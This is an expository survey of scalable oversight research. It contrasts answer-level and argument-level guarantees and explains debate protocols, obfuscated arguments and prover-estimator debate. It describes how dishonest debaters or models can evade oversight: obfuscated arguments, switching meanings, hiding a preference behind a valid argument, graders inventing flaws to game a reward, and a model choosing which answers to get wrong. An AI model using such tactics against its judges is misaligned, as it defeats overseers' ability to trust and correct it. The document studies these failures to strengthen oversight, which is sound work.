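# Answer-Level and Argument-Level Guarantees in Scalable Oversight

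## What each guarantee promises

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work the supervisor cannot fully check, because they lack the expertise or because checking would take too long. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a language model that drafts long legal contracts. A lawyer could read every passage, but that is too much reading for a single training label. The usual way to train such models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's ratings of outputs. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that this method therefore depends on people being able to judge those outputs.

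Researchers have proposed several protocols for this situation. Each protocol sets fixed rules for an exchange between a judge and one or more stronger AI systems. The judge is a person or a smaller model that is trusted but limited, and the procedure relies on its verdicts. In debate, two AI systems called debaters argue against each other, each pointing out flaws in the other's case, and the judge picks a winner. In other protocols, one strong system, the prover, makes a claim and defends it while the judge, usually called the verifier in this setting, asks questions. The terms prover and verifier come from the theory of interactive proofs, the part of computer science that studies how a weak computer can check claims made by a powerful but untrusted one.

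These protocols produce a verdict on an answer, and most also produce an argument for it, so designers can offer two kinds of guarantees. An answer-level guarantee bounds how often the protocol endorses a wrong final answer, while an argument-level guarantee bounds how often it endorses an argument containing an invalid step that nobody flagged.

### One fraction, four cases

Here is a three-step argument answering the question "What is 16/64 in lowest terms?" Step 1: the fraction is 16/64. Step 2: there is a six above and below the line, so the sixes cancel, which leaves 1/4. Step 3: 1 and 4 share no factor larger than 1, so 1/4 is the answer.

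The answer is right, but step 2 is invalid because it treats digits as factors. The 6 in 16 stands for six units and the 6 in 64 for six tens. Cancelling the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, but 13/34 is about 0.38 and already in lowest terms. MathWorld's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists exactly four proper fractions with a two-digit numerator and denominator for which this kind of cancellation gives the right answer: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. The error can also be easy to miss. *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (Ekhad, 2017) retells a story about a teacher who "simplified" 64/16 by cancelling the sixes and waited a whole minute before any student objected.

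To state the guarantees exactly, write x for the question, a for the answer and s₁, …, sₙ for the steps of the argument. Let V be the verdict, accept or reject, and let F be the set of steps that somebody in the protocol has flagged as invalid. Let B be the set of steps that really are invalid. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), which deals with mathematical reasoning in language models, offers a usable test of validity: compare each step with the problem and the steps before it, score it 1 if it contains no error and 0 if it contains any, and multiply the scores. The product is 1 only if every step is correct, which is to say only if B is empty. The two guarantees are then:

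Answer-level: Pr[V = accept, and a is a wrong answer to x] ≤ ε

Argument-level: Pr[V = accept, and some step in B is missing from F] ≤ η

The probability is over the random choices of the judge and the AI systems and, in some protocols, the random draw of the question. In the fraction example, B contains only step 2. A judge who accepts the argument without comment makes an argument-level error but no answer-level error. A judge who accepts 1/4 but adds that step 2 is invalid makes neither error.

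| | Every step valid | Some step invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 16/64 = 1/4, by dividing both numbers by 16 | 16/64 = 1/4, by cancelling the sixes |
| Answer wrong | Empty if premises count as steps. Otherwise: 16/64 miscopied as 16/48, then correctly reduced to 1/3 | 13/34 = 1/4, by cancelling the threes |

Under both definitions, accepting the division by 16 is harmless and accepting the cancelled threes without a flag is an error. The guarantees differ on the cancelled sixes, where the answer is right but the argument is flawed. The miscopied fraction raises only a question of classification. *Right Is Not Enough* compares each step with the problem itself, so its definition counts the miscopying itself as an invalid step, and the example moves to the cell on its right.

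Such cases occur in real data. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked a model to plant errors in expert solutions to university-level problems. In 4 of the 95 solutions that survived their review, the corrupted reasoning still reached the correct answer. The proportion was much higher in their programming data, where human annotators found problems in 323 of 648 explanations that argued for the correct verdict on a piece of code. This is not an estimate of the rate for current systems, because the explanations came from an early version of GPT-4, and in many cases the prompt told it which verdict to justify. The result does suggest that a model asked to justify a correct verdict can easily do so badly.

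### Completeness and soundness

In the theory of interactive proofs, the two standard requirements for a protocol are completeness and soundness. In the definition Chen and colleagues use, a protocol is complete if, for every true claim, there is an honest prover strategy that the verifier accepts with probability 1. It is sound with error δ if the verifier accepts any false claim with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the prover follows. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) calls rejecting an honest proof of a true claim a completeness error, and accepting a false claim a soundness error. Neither property is useful alone, because a judge can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything.

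A soundness guarantee must hold for every strategy the AI could use, including those it rarely chooses. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge believes it. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, a 2024 Claude model chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would have a low error rate with that model despite providing no oversight. Its soundness error is still 100%, because an AI that chose to lie would succeed every time.

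Soundness limits the share of false claims that the judge accepts, so a soundness error of δ implies an answer-level guarantee with ε no larger than δ. The share of accepted answers that are wrong can be far larger than δ. Suppose the soundness error is 5%, the judge accepts all correct answers, and 90% of the answers it receives are wrong. Of every 1,000 answers, the judge then accepts 100 correct ones and 45 wrong ones, so nearly a third of the accepted answers are wrong.

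Protocols differ in what they count as a wrong claim, which makes the two guarantees easy to confuse. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a solution correct if its final answer matches the known answer. Their soundness condition requires the verifier to reject incorrect solutions from any prover in the same model family, but a solution that cancels the sixes and reaches the known answer counts as correct. Their soundness is therefore an answer-level property, even though the verifier reads the whole solution. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by contrast, counts it as a breach of soundness when a language-model verifier misses a flawed argument, and as a breach of completeness when the verifier rejects an argument needlessly. It expects both soundness and completeness from a verifier working near the limit of its own competence.

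When the judge is fallible, reducing one of the two errors can also increase the other. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, call a review (δ, γ)-certified if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. In one of their examples, an organizer checks a model's conference schedule for clashes by testing randomly chosen requirements. If a bad schedule breaks at least a tenth of its requirements, 29 random checks bring the chance of accepting it below 5%. But if the organizer misreads a sound entry in 1% of checks and rejects at the first apparent failure, a perfect schedule passes all 29 checks only about 75% of the time. More checks would make the organizer less likely to accept a bad schedule but more likely to reject a perfect one.

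### Detecting a flaw and locating it

So far the argument-level guarantee covers only the arguments the judge accepts. For rejected arguments, it should also require the protocol to locate the flaw. A judge with a calculator can reject 13/34 = 1/4 by dividing 13 by 34 and seeing that the result is not 0.25, but this doesn't show where the argument went wrong. A judge using the same check would also accept the argument that cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, since 16 divided by 64 is exactly 0.25.

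The full argument-level demand thus has two halves. Accepted arguments should contain no unflagged error, which is the bound η above. Rejected arguments that are flawed should come with the flaw located:

Pr[V = reject, B is not empty, and F contains no step of B] ≤ λ

A protocol can satisfy either half alone. A checker that tests every step perfectly but reports only "accept" or "reject" never accepts an unflagged error, but it doesn't show where any error is. A checker that looks only for miscopied numbers, and rejects only when it finds one, names a genuine flaw in every rejection but accepts the cancelled sixes. In some arguments, locating the flaw may be infeasible for anyone. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which finding the flaw is computationally intractable for both debaters.

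Both halves have a cheap loophole. A critic that flags every step of every argument leaves no invalid step unflagged and always includes the true flaw among its flags. A usable guarantee needs a third bound, on false alarms:

Pr[F contains a step that is valid] ≤ φ

False alarms of this kind have already been a problem in training. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, with a reward of 1 minus the distance between its grade and an expert's. They saw that when a proof was flawed, the grader could earn the full reward by giving the right grade while inventing issues. So they trained a second model to check whether the reported issues were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the reward by its score. The accuracy of the grades stayed the same, so a measure of detection alone would have shown no improvement.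 The average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the size of that gain is uncertain because the second model supplied the quality scores.

Benchmarks can build these conditions into their scoring. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) credits a verifier on a flawed proof only if it identifies the first fatal error and raises no material false positives. It does not penalize objections to steps after that error, which is sensible because later steps are often wrong because of it. Recchia and colleagues observe that most research on scalable oversight has examined only whether judges reach the right yes-or-no decision about a solution, and has focused far less on whether they reject a flawed one for its actual flaw.

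An argument-level guarantee also needs a threshold for what counts as invalid. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) separates critical errors, which are demonstrably false or illogical, from justification gaps, where a step may well be true but the proof gives too little support for it. For example, a proof that states "16/64 = 1/4" with no working has a justification gap, but one that reaches it by cancelling the sixes contains a critical error. Counting every gap as a flaw would mean rejecting most published mathematics, while ignoring all gaps would let a prover hide a false step by omitting its support.

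### When a sound argument secures the answer

Under the right conditions an argument-level guarantee includes an answer-level one. Suppose that premises count as steps, so that a false premise is an invalid step. Suppose that each valid step follows necessarily from the question and the steps before it, that the last step states the answer, and that the judge accepts only when no flags stand. If all the steps are valid, the premises are true, everything derived from them is true, and so is the answer. An accepted wrong answer must therefore come with at least one unflagged invalid step, and

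Pr[accept and wrong answer] ≤ Pr[accept and unflagged invalid step] ≤ η

Each condition matters. If nobody checks the premises, and they are false with probability π, the bound on wrong answers rises to η + π. If the judge may accept an argument despite a flag, the implication fails. A judge who accepts 13/34 = 1/4 while noting that step 2 is invalid has respected the argument-level bound but endorsed a wrong answer. The condition that steps follow necessarily is hard to meet outside mathematics and code. A doctor can reasonably infer a diagnosis from symptoms and still be wrong. If each of ten inferences holds with probability 95% given that the earlier ones hold, all ten hold about 60% of the time.

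The converse fails, as the cancelled sixes show, and it can fail even in a protocol that works as intended. Chen and colleagues study long computations that repeatedly consult a source such as human judgment. They call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the source's answers are wrong. In one of their protocols, the prover commits cryptographically to a complete list of queries and answers, so that it cannot alter them later. It then proves that the output follows from the list, and the verifier checks a few entries chosen at random. Suppose the list has 10,000 entries and the computation tolerates errors in 1% of them. A false output requires more than 100 wrong entries, and 300 random checks miss all of them less than 5% of the time. A list with three wrong entries still yields the correct output, and it passes the same 300 checks about 91% of the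 time. Passing the checks therefore gives the verifier good reason to trust the output but very little reason to believe that every entry is right.

That tradeoff is worthwhile for many purposes. Checking every entry would defeat the point of the protocol, and three errors do no harm if people will use only the output. The errors matter when someone reuses the intermediate results, or applies to 13/34 a method that happened to work on 16/64.

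Requiring a valid argument can also mean losing correct answers. Recchia and colleagues imagine a debater that must say which word is most likely to come next in an unfinished document. It may find the right word through statistical patterns it cannot explain, while another word is easier to defend. A judge who insists on a checkable argument will then reject the better answer, or training may push the debater towards the more defensible one. Experts who judge by trained eye may likewise be unable to explain a correct answer. Argument-level completeness requires an honest system both to know the answer and to show why it is right, and in some domains nobody can do that yet.

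### Valid arguments and faithful ones

An argument is valid if its steps are correct, and faithful if it reports how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model recalls from its training data that 16/64 is 1/4, then writes that it divided the numerator and denominator by 16. Its argument is valid but unfaithful. If the model had instead cancelled the sixes and said so, its argument would be faithful but invalid.

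The argument-level guarantee concerns only validity. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a strength and call it "verifiability without transparency". Their reviewer decides whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences or a supporting derivation, without seeing the model's internal state or trying to reconstruct how the model arrived at the claim. Kirchner and colleagues likewise separate legibility from how the prover reasoned. A solution is legible if a weaker checker can follow it and would notice an error in it. They note that a system can be legible without revealing how the prover reasoned, and can also reveal its reasoning without being legible.

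Some descriptions of scalable oversight set a more demanding goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims for an oversight signal as good as one from a human who understood all the reasons why the system produced its output. A valid argument may not include those reasons. If a model recommends a supplier because of a hidden preference and then writes a correct cost comparison that favours the same supplier, every step passes and the preference stays hidden. Detecting the preference requires evidence from outside the argument, such as the model's internals or its behaviour when the cost comparison favours a different supplier.

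### Incentives in training and checks on a single output

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distinguish two ways to understand the whole problem. The goal can be a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy, or a mechanism that detects false statements when the model is used. Answer-level and argument-level guarantees can each take either form, but a guarantee about training is much weaker evidence about any particular output.

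Their metric shows why. They score a protocol by the logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to the true answer when the AI argues for it, minus the logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to the false answer when the AI argues for that. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. Because the score is positive, the AI is rewarded more for telling the truth, and training pushes it toward honesty. But the same judge would give a lie a 60% chance of being true if a single AI argued for it.

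Theorems about training games usually concern an equilibrium, a state in which no player could gain by changing its strategy. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, hopes to prove that, given enough resources, training by debate yields a system that succeeds with probability 1 − ε. Such a result applies to a real model only if training has come close to the equilibrium, so *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists this among the claims a developer must defend. If ε is one in a thousand, a model that answers a million questions still gets about a thousand wrong. UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model could choose which questions it gets wrong, whereas standard learning theory treats the errors as random.

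A guarantee for a single output has to hold for the claim at hand. Zhang and colleagues' bound applies to each false claim separately, with no averaging over tasks, and holds whatever strategy the model follows. The organizer with the conference schedule doesn't need to know anything about how the model was trained, but does have to carry out the checks every time a new schedule arrives. A model trained by debate may later answer users with no opponent present to flag errors. A user who then receives "1/4, by cancelling the sixes" can rely only on the habits the model learned in training to prevent the error in step 2.

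## Debate theorems that require the opponent to find the flaw

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, before a human judge decides who wins. The game is zero-sum. The debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a false one, and both may give the same answer.

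In one example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate never reaches other relevant points, such as beaches and weather, because it follows one line through a tree of all possible points and counterpoints. The idea is that each debater attacks the other's weakest point, so a single line can be good evidence about the whole tree. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

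### What the 2018 theorem proves

For the mathematics, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. The debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice argues that the answer to a question q is yes, Bob argues that it is no, and they alternate messages x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁. H then reads everything and outputs 1 if Alice wins. Alice can force a win exactly when

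∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening message such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on until H rules in her favour. If Alice sends a single message and Bob sends none, H can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. If the number of messages may grow polynomially with the length of the question, H can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because, by a textbook result, every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula of this shape.

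The theorem shows that the debater with the correct answer wins under optimal play, but not that everything the winner said was true. Irving and colleagues make a similar point about Go: an amateur can easily tell who won a game but may not know which moves were mistakes.

Their example of counting primes shows what the opponent must do to play optimally. Suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes between 1 and 16, when there are 6. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, Bob challenges one half, and they repeat this until a single number is left.

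| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up in each round and that 15 is not prime, so Alice loses. For numbers up to 2ⁿ, the debate needs only n rounds. But Bob has to choose the false half every time. If he had challenged 1–8 in the first round, Alice could have told the truth from then on and won with a wrong total. If Bob guessed, he would reach the false claim about 15 only one time in 16, and for numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ his chance would be one in 2¹⁰⁰. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming Bob has enough computing power to count the primes in each half himself.

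An opponent this strong would also defeat bad arguments for right answers. If Alice gives the correct total of 6 but splits it into 3 and 3, when the true counts are 4 and 2, Bob can challenge either half and win. So the game can enforce more than the theorem guarantees, though only for the claims Alice states, and she never has to break down the ranges that Bob doesn't challenge.

In the paper's one experiment, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, taking turns to reveal pixels to a judge who saw nothing else. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% when the pixels were random to 88.9% when the debaters chose them. The experiment did not test whether debaters could find flaws, because they couldn't lie about a pixel and so there were no false statements to find.

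### Debates between people

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in the second half of 2019. One debater defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a worse one by any means. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One example is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They mostly ran debates among themselves and changed the rules whenever a dishonest strategy worked. Their main findings are therefore descriptions of those strategies, without a success rate.

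At first the debaters exchanged free text, which failed even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. The honest debater could not keep the dishonest one on the weak part of the argument. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had an uneven density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question, then asked another to change the subject. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

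The team then made the debates recursive. Each debater supported their position with two to four claims, all within 250 characters, and objected to the other's claims. The next round dealt with a single disputed objection, and whoever won the last round won the debate. This resembles the prime-counting game, but words are less precise than numbers. One dishonest argument said that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. The displacement increases if "the iceberg" means only the ice. But water spills over only if the displacement of the ice and the air together increases, which it doesn't. The dishonest debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which claim was under attack.

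To stop this, the team introduced cross-examination. A debater could question a copy of the opponent saved when it made a statement, before it knew where the debate would go. The copy either committed to one meaning, which showed the honest debater where to attack, or gave inconsistent answers that the judge could see. People can't be copied this way, so one substitute was to rewind the debate whenever an answer surprised the other side. With computationally unlimited debaters, cross-examination extends the 2018 theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

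Barnes found a remaining difficulty while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that, without friction, they must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Playing the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Playing the honest side, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault.

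### Knowing that an argument is wrong but not where

Barnes and Christiano named the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* in December 2020. An obfuscated argument contains a few flawed steps among many sound ones. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither can feasibly find a flawed step. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

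Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that both debaters think has a 50% chance of being true, and argues for both A and "if A then F". Together these prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false, but nobody knows which. The debater can then support each of the two in the same way with a new uncertain statement, which gives four claims, again with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims. Every inference is valid, and a judge who checks one claim at random has about a 0.1% chance of picking the false one.

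Researchers testing debate on physics questions report that they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying. The honest arguments were not obviously different, because they too were long and depended on many claims. The researchers laid out two honest arguments as trees, and each already had about 30 claims with less than half the tree filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an individual claim to side with the honest debater. If an argument needs 60 independent claims and the judge is 99% sure of each, the probability that all 60 hold is only about 55%.

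The judge has no good rule for an argument that the opponent rejects but cannot find a flaw in. The 2019 rules let such an argument stand, which allows a dishonest debater to win with a wrong answer. If the judge rejected such arguments instead, a dishonest opponent could defeat an honest one just by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere.

### The primality example

The standard illustration is that one can prove a number is composite without finding its factors. If N is an odd prime, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the test doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13.

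Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 91 is prime. They split the numbers from 2 to 90 into nine intervals, 2–10, 11–20 and so on up to 81–90, and claim that none of them contains a factor of 91. If all nine claims were true, 91 would be prime, so the argument is valid. But the first two claims are false because 91 = 7 × 13, and an opponent can find this with a little division.

The flaw is much harder to find if 91 is replaced with the product of two secret primes, each 300 digits long. A computer can still run the remainder test almost instantly, so both debaters know that the number is composite. But no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a feasible time. If the dishonest debater splits the range into a million intervals, at most two of the million claims are false. An opponent who challenges one at random has at most a 2-in-a-million chance of picking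 a false claim, and must then keep guessing correctly as the debater splits that interval further. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know the factors either. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses this interval version. Barnes and Christiano's original has two claims, that the number has no prime factor below some X and none above it, with X chosen so that both claims seem equally likely to be false.

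The honest debater can offer the remainder test and a proof that it works, but the dishonest debater can respond in the same way, by insisting that the proof contains an error they can't locate. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that an error in a short proof is far easier to find than a factor of a huge number, so the failure to name one is stronger evidence. Barnes and Christiano found no comparable way to tell the two sides apart in the physics debates.

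They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power. Debate might still let people check arguments too long for them to read, but only if the debaters could check those arguments themselves.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, study what debate can do within that limit. They treat an argument as the result of following a set of instructions for T steps. Some steps need human judgement, which they model as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any query. In one example, the instructions are for reviewing the research on caffeine and learning in students, and one query to the oracle is whether a given study has a clear methodological flaw. The debaters predict what a human would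 answer, and only the judge asks real people.

When the oracle always gives the same answer to the same query, the protocol is simple:

1. Alice writes out the result of every step.
2. Bob names one step he says is wrong and the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks that one step, with at most one question to a human. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

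Bob can always find an error if there is one by following the same instructions himself and comparing his results with Alice's. The first entry that differs must be a real mistake, because everything before it matches a correct run. Alice can't obfuscate, since even a flaw she couldn't locate herself would show up when Bob repeats the work. If the instructions take T steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, only slightly more than it takes to follow them once, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions humans must answer doesn't grow with T.

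A judge without Bob would have to rely on random checks, which easily miss a single wrong entry. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol works for every computation that consults an oracle. Intuitively, when the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier would have to check them all. In a debate, the judge only has to check the one entry that the opponent points to.

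### How close this comes to an argument-level guarantee

Formally, the theorem is still about answers. Its soundness condition applies when the correct answer is no, and its completeness condition protects an honest Alice when the correct answer is yes. Neither condition covers the case where Alice reaches the right answer by a wrong step, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

The protocol achieves more than the theorem guarantees. In a second version, Alice proposes a solution with a written justification, and the instructions require her to check every step. If the justification cancels the sixes, a correct check fails at that step. Alice can claim that the justification passed only by recording a false result somewhere, and Bob wins by pointing to it. He has the same incentive whether the final answer is right or wrong, because he gains whenever Alice loses.

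In this version, if the oracle is reliable and Bob is honest, every error rate in the argument-level guarantee is zero. The judge accepts no argument with an unflagged invalid step, and rejects a flawed argument only when Bob has located a real error. A false alarm doesn't lead to a rejection, because the judge checks the step Bob names and Bob loses if that step is sound.

However, the protocol counts whatever the oracle approves as valid. If people consistently misjudge some kind of step, the debaters will learn to predict the misjudgement, and the protocol will accept the step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to oracles that are wrong on some queries. They also assume that the debaters can predict human answers accurately, which they suggest may overestimate the systems' ability.

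The guarantee also weakens when human answers vary. In the caffeine example, Alice might say that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the result with her figure. The protocol has to allow small errors in Alice's probabilities, so the theorem requires that the final answer not be too sensitive to them. Shifting the oracle's probabilities by some amount must change the probability of the final answer by at most K times that amount, where K is a constant. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, Bob should let Alice's figure stand if it is within a third of a percentage point of his own estimate. Many of her figures can therefore be slightly wrong without being disputed, and the guarantee covers only the final answer.

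With the same constants, the judge draws about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step. The constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a tighter analysis could presumably lower this number, but it shows how large a "constant" amount of human judgement can be. The number of samples also grows with K², and K can be as large as T for a fragile argument. Unless K is well below the square root of T, the protocol saves nothing over checking every step.

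Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debate in deployment, without human judges, and trust Alice's output as long as Bob raises no objection. Users would still see Bob's objections, but nobody would check whether they were justified. Irving and colleagues say it is enough to stop once the debaters have given their answers, in which case users would see no objections.

### What the debaters have to compute

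The protocol requires little work from the judge but much more from the debaters. Alice must write an argument in which a human could check every step, and Bob must be able to repeat it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible in practice. A model may answer a question quickly using patterns it learned from its training data, while an argument that people could check might need as many steps as there are entries in the training set. Even if the checkable argument is only polynomially longer, as it should be in theory, it may still be impractically long. For example, squaring the length turns 10,000 steps into 100 million.

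Recursing again is the obvious remedy, but it requires Bob to know which step of an argument is false. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that only the AI systems understand, and each can be expanded into 1,000 steps that a human could check. Writing out everything takes a million steps. If Alice instead writes the short argument, Bob chooses one step, and Alice expands only that one, the total is 2,000. But if neither debater knows which step is false, the obfuscation problem returns, because Bob has to work through all of the expansions and the shortcut saves no work.

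Debate therefore comes close to an argument-level guarantee when the debaters can write out and check the whole argument. Recursion makes longer arguments feasible, but then even an answer-level guarantee holds only if the opponent can tell which branch is false.

### Barnes's two hopes

Barnes returned to the problem in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She sees obfuscation as a problem for completeness. A judge can stay sound by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but will then ignore many honest arguments too. She describes two broad reasons for hope.

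Obfuscation may rarely matter in practice. Barnes's recipe for building obfuscated arguments might fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organized. Or the honest debater might usually have an argument that is short and stable, meaning that a few wrong subclaims can't overturn its conclusion. Barnes suspects that the honest debaters in her experiments could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving's protocol, prover-estimator debate, relies on stable arguments to establish true answers.

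One counterexample Barnes mentions is unsupervised translation, where a system learns to translate without seeing any translated text. The system may have good grounds for a translation but no short argument for it. It is unknown how common such cases are. Later experiments, including *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), measured whether judges chose the right answer. Irving thinks the work since 2020 has been too underpowered to detect obfuscation. Jacob Pfau suggests testing for stable arguments with questions such as whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. Only the debaters would see the proof, so they would have to argue from what makes a proof natural.

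Even if this hope is right, it mainly helps with answers, because a judge can accept a stable argument that contains a few wrong subclaims.

Barnes's other hope, which is closer to an argument-level guarantee, is that a protocol might recognize when the debaters understand an argument well enough to know which branch would contain a flaw if there were one. An opponent's failure to name a flaw would then be good evidence that none exists. In the primality example, someone who understands the mathematics can quickly tell whether a lemma in the proof of the test is correct, but nobody can tell whether an interval contains a factor just by looking at it.

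*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes one attempt to build such a protocol. Bob multiplies two primes he chose and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether a certain interval contains a factor of the product. If she confidently says no and is wrong, Bob can prove that she is claiming knowledge she doesn't have. The test works only if Bob can create problems with known answers and Alice can't distinguish them from the real one. For some cryptographic puzzles, creating a solved example is as hard as solving the puzzle. Alice could also answer "I don't know" to the test question, and the judge would then need some reason to think the test question was as hard as the original. A reply under the post concedes that its authors don't know how to make this similarity precise.

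Barnes notes that the protocol, if it succeeds, could extend trust to long, fragile arguments that the debaters really understand, but models may also know things for which no human-understandable argument exists, and the protocol would not cover those.

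## Debate theorems that secure the answer without finding the flaw

A debate protocol can also drop the requirement that Bob point to the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice must then say where his estimates are wrong. If her argument is obfuscated, so that neither of them can find the flaw, she can't reliably find a mistake in his estimates either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) used this to prove a guarantee for the final answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In July 2026 they corrected a definition that the proof depends on.

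### Prover-estimator debate round by round

Before the debate, everyone agrees on an aggregation rule, on the number of levels d, and on a limit ρ for how fragile an argument may be. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw that neither side controls turns his probability into a yes or a no. Alice earns a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
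2. Alice says whether Bob's probability p for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob takes the subclaims in order. He gives each a probability of being true, given the values drawn so far, and another random draw fixes its value.
4. The aggregation rule turns the drawn values into a verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she earns the round's stake times (verdict − p). If she said "too high", she earns the stake times (p − verdict), and "about right" earns nothing. Bob loses whatever she gains.
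5. Alice picks one subclaim to debate further, and Bob's overall probability for it becomes the new p.
6. At the bottom level the judge rules on the claim directly, and this ruling replaces the verdict.

The stake grows by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the opening reward is 1/256, the next three stakes are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the stake on the judge's ruling is 1.

In the primality example of an obfuscated argument, suppose Alice uses 99 intervals that run only up to the square root of N. Exactly one of her subclaims is then false, since only the smaller of N's two secret prime factors lies in that range. Both debaters know that N is composite, but each considers the factor equally likely to be in any interval.

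Bob gives "N is prime" a probability of 0 and the first subclaim a probability of 98/99. If the first subclaim is drawn as true, he gives the second 97/98, and so on. Once a subclaim is drawn as false, he gives all the rest a probability of 1. Every series of draws therefore contains exactly one false subclaim, so the rule "all must hold" returns the verdict 0, as Bob predicted. For this to work, his probabilities must depend on the earlier draws. If he gave each subclaim 98/99 regardless, all 99 would come out true about 37% of the time, and Alice could profit by saying that his 0 was too low.

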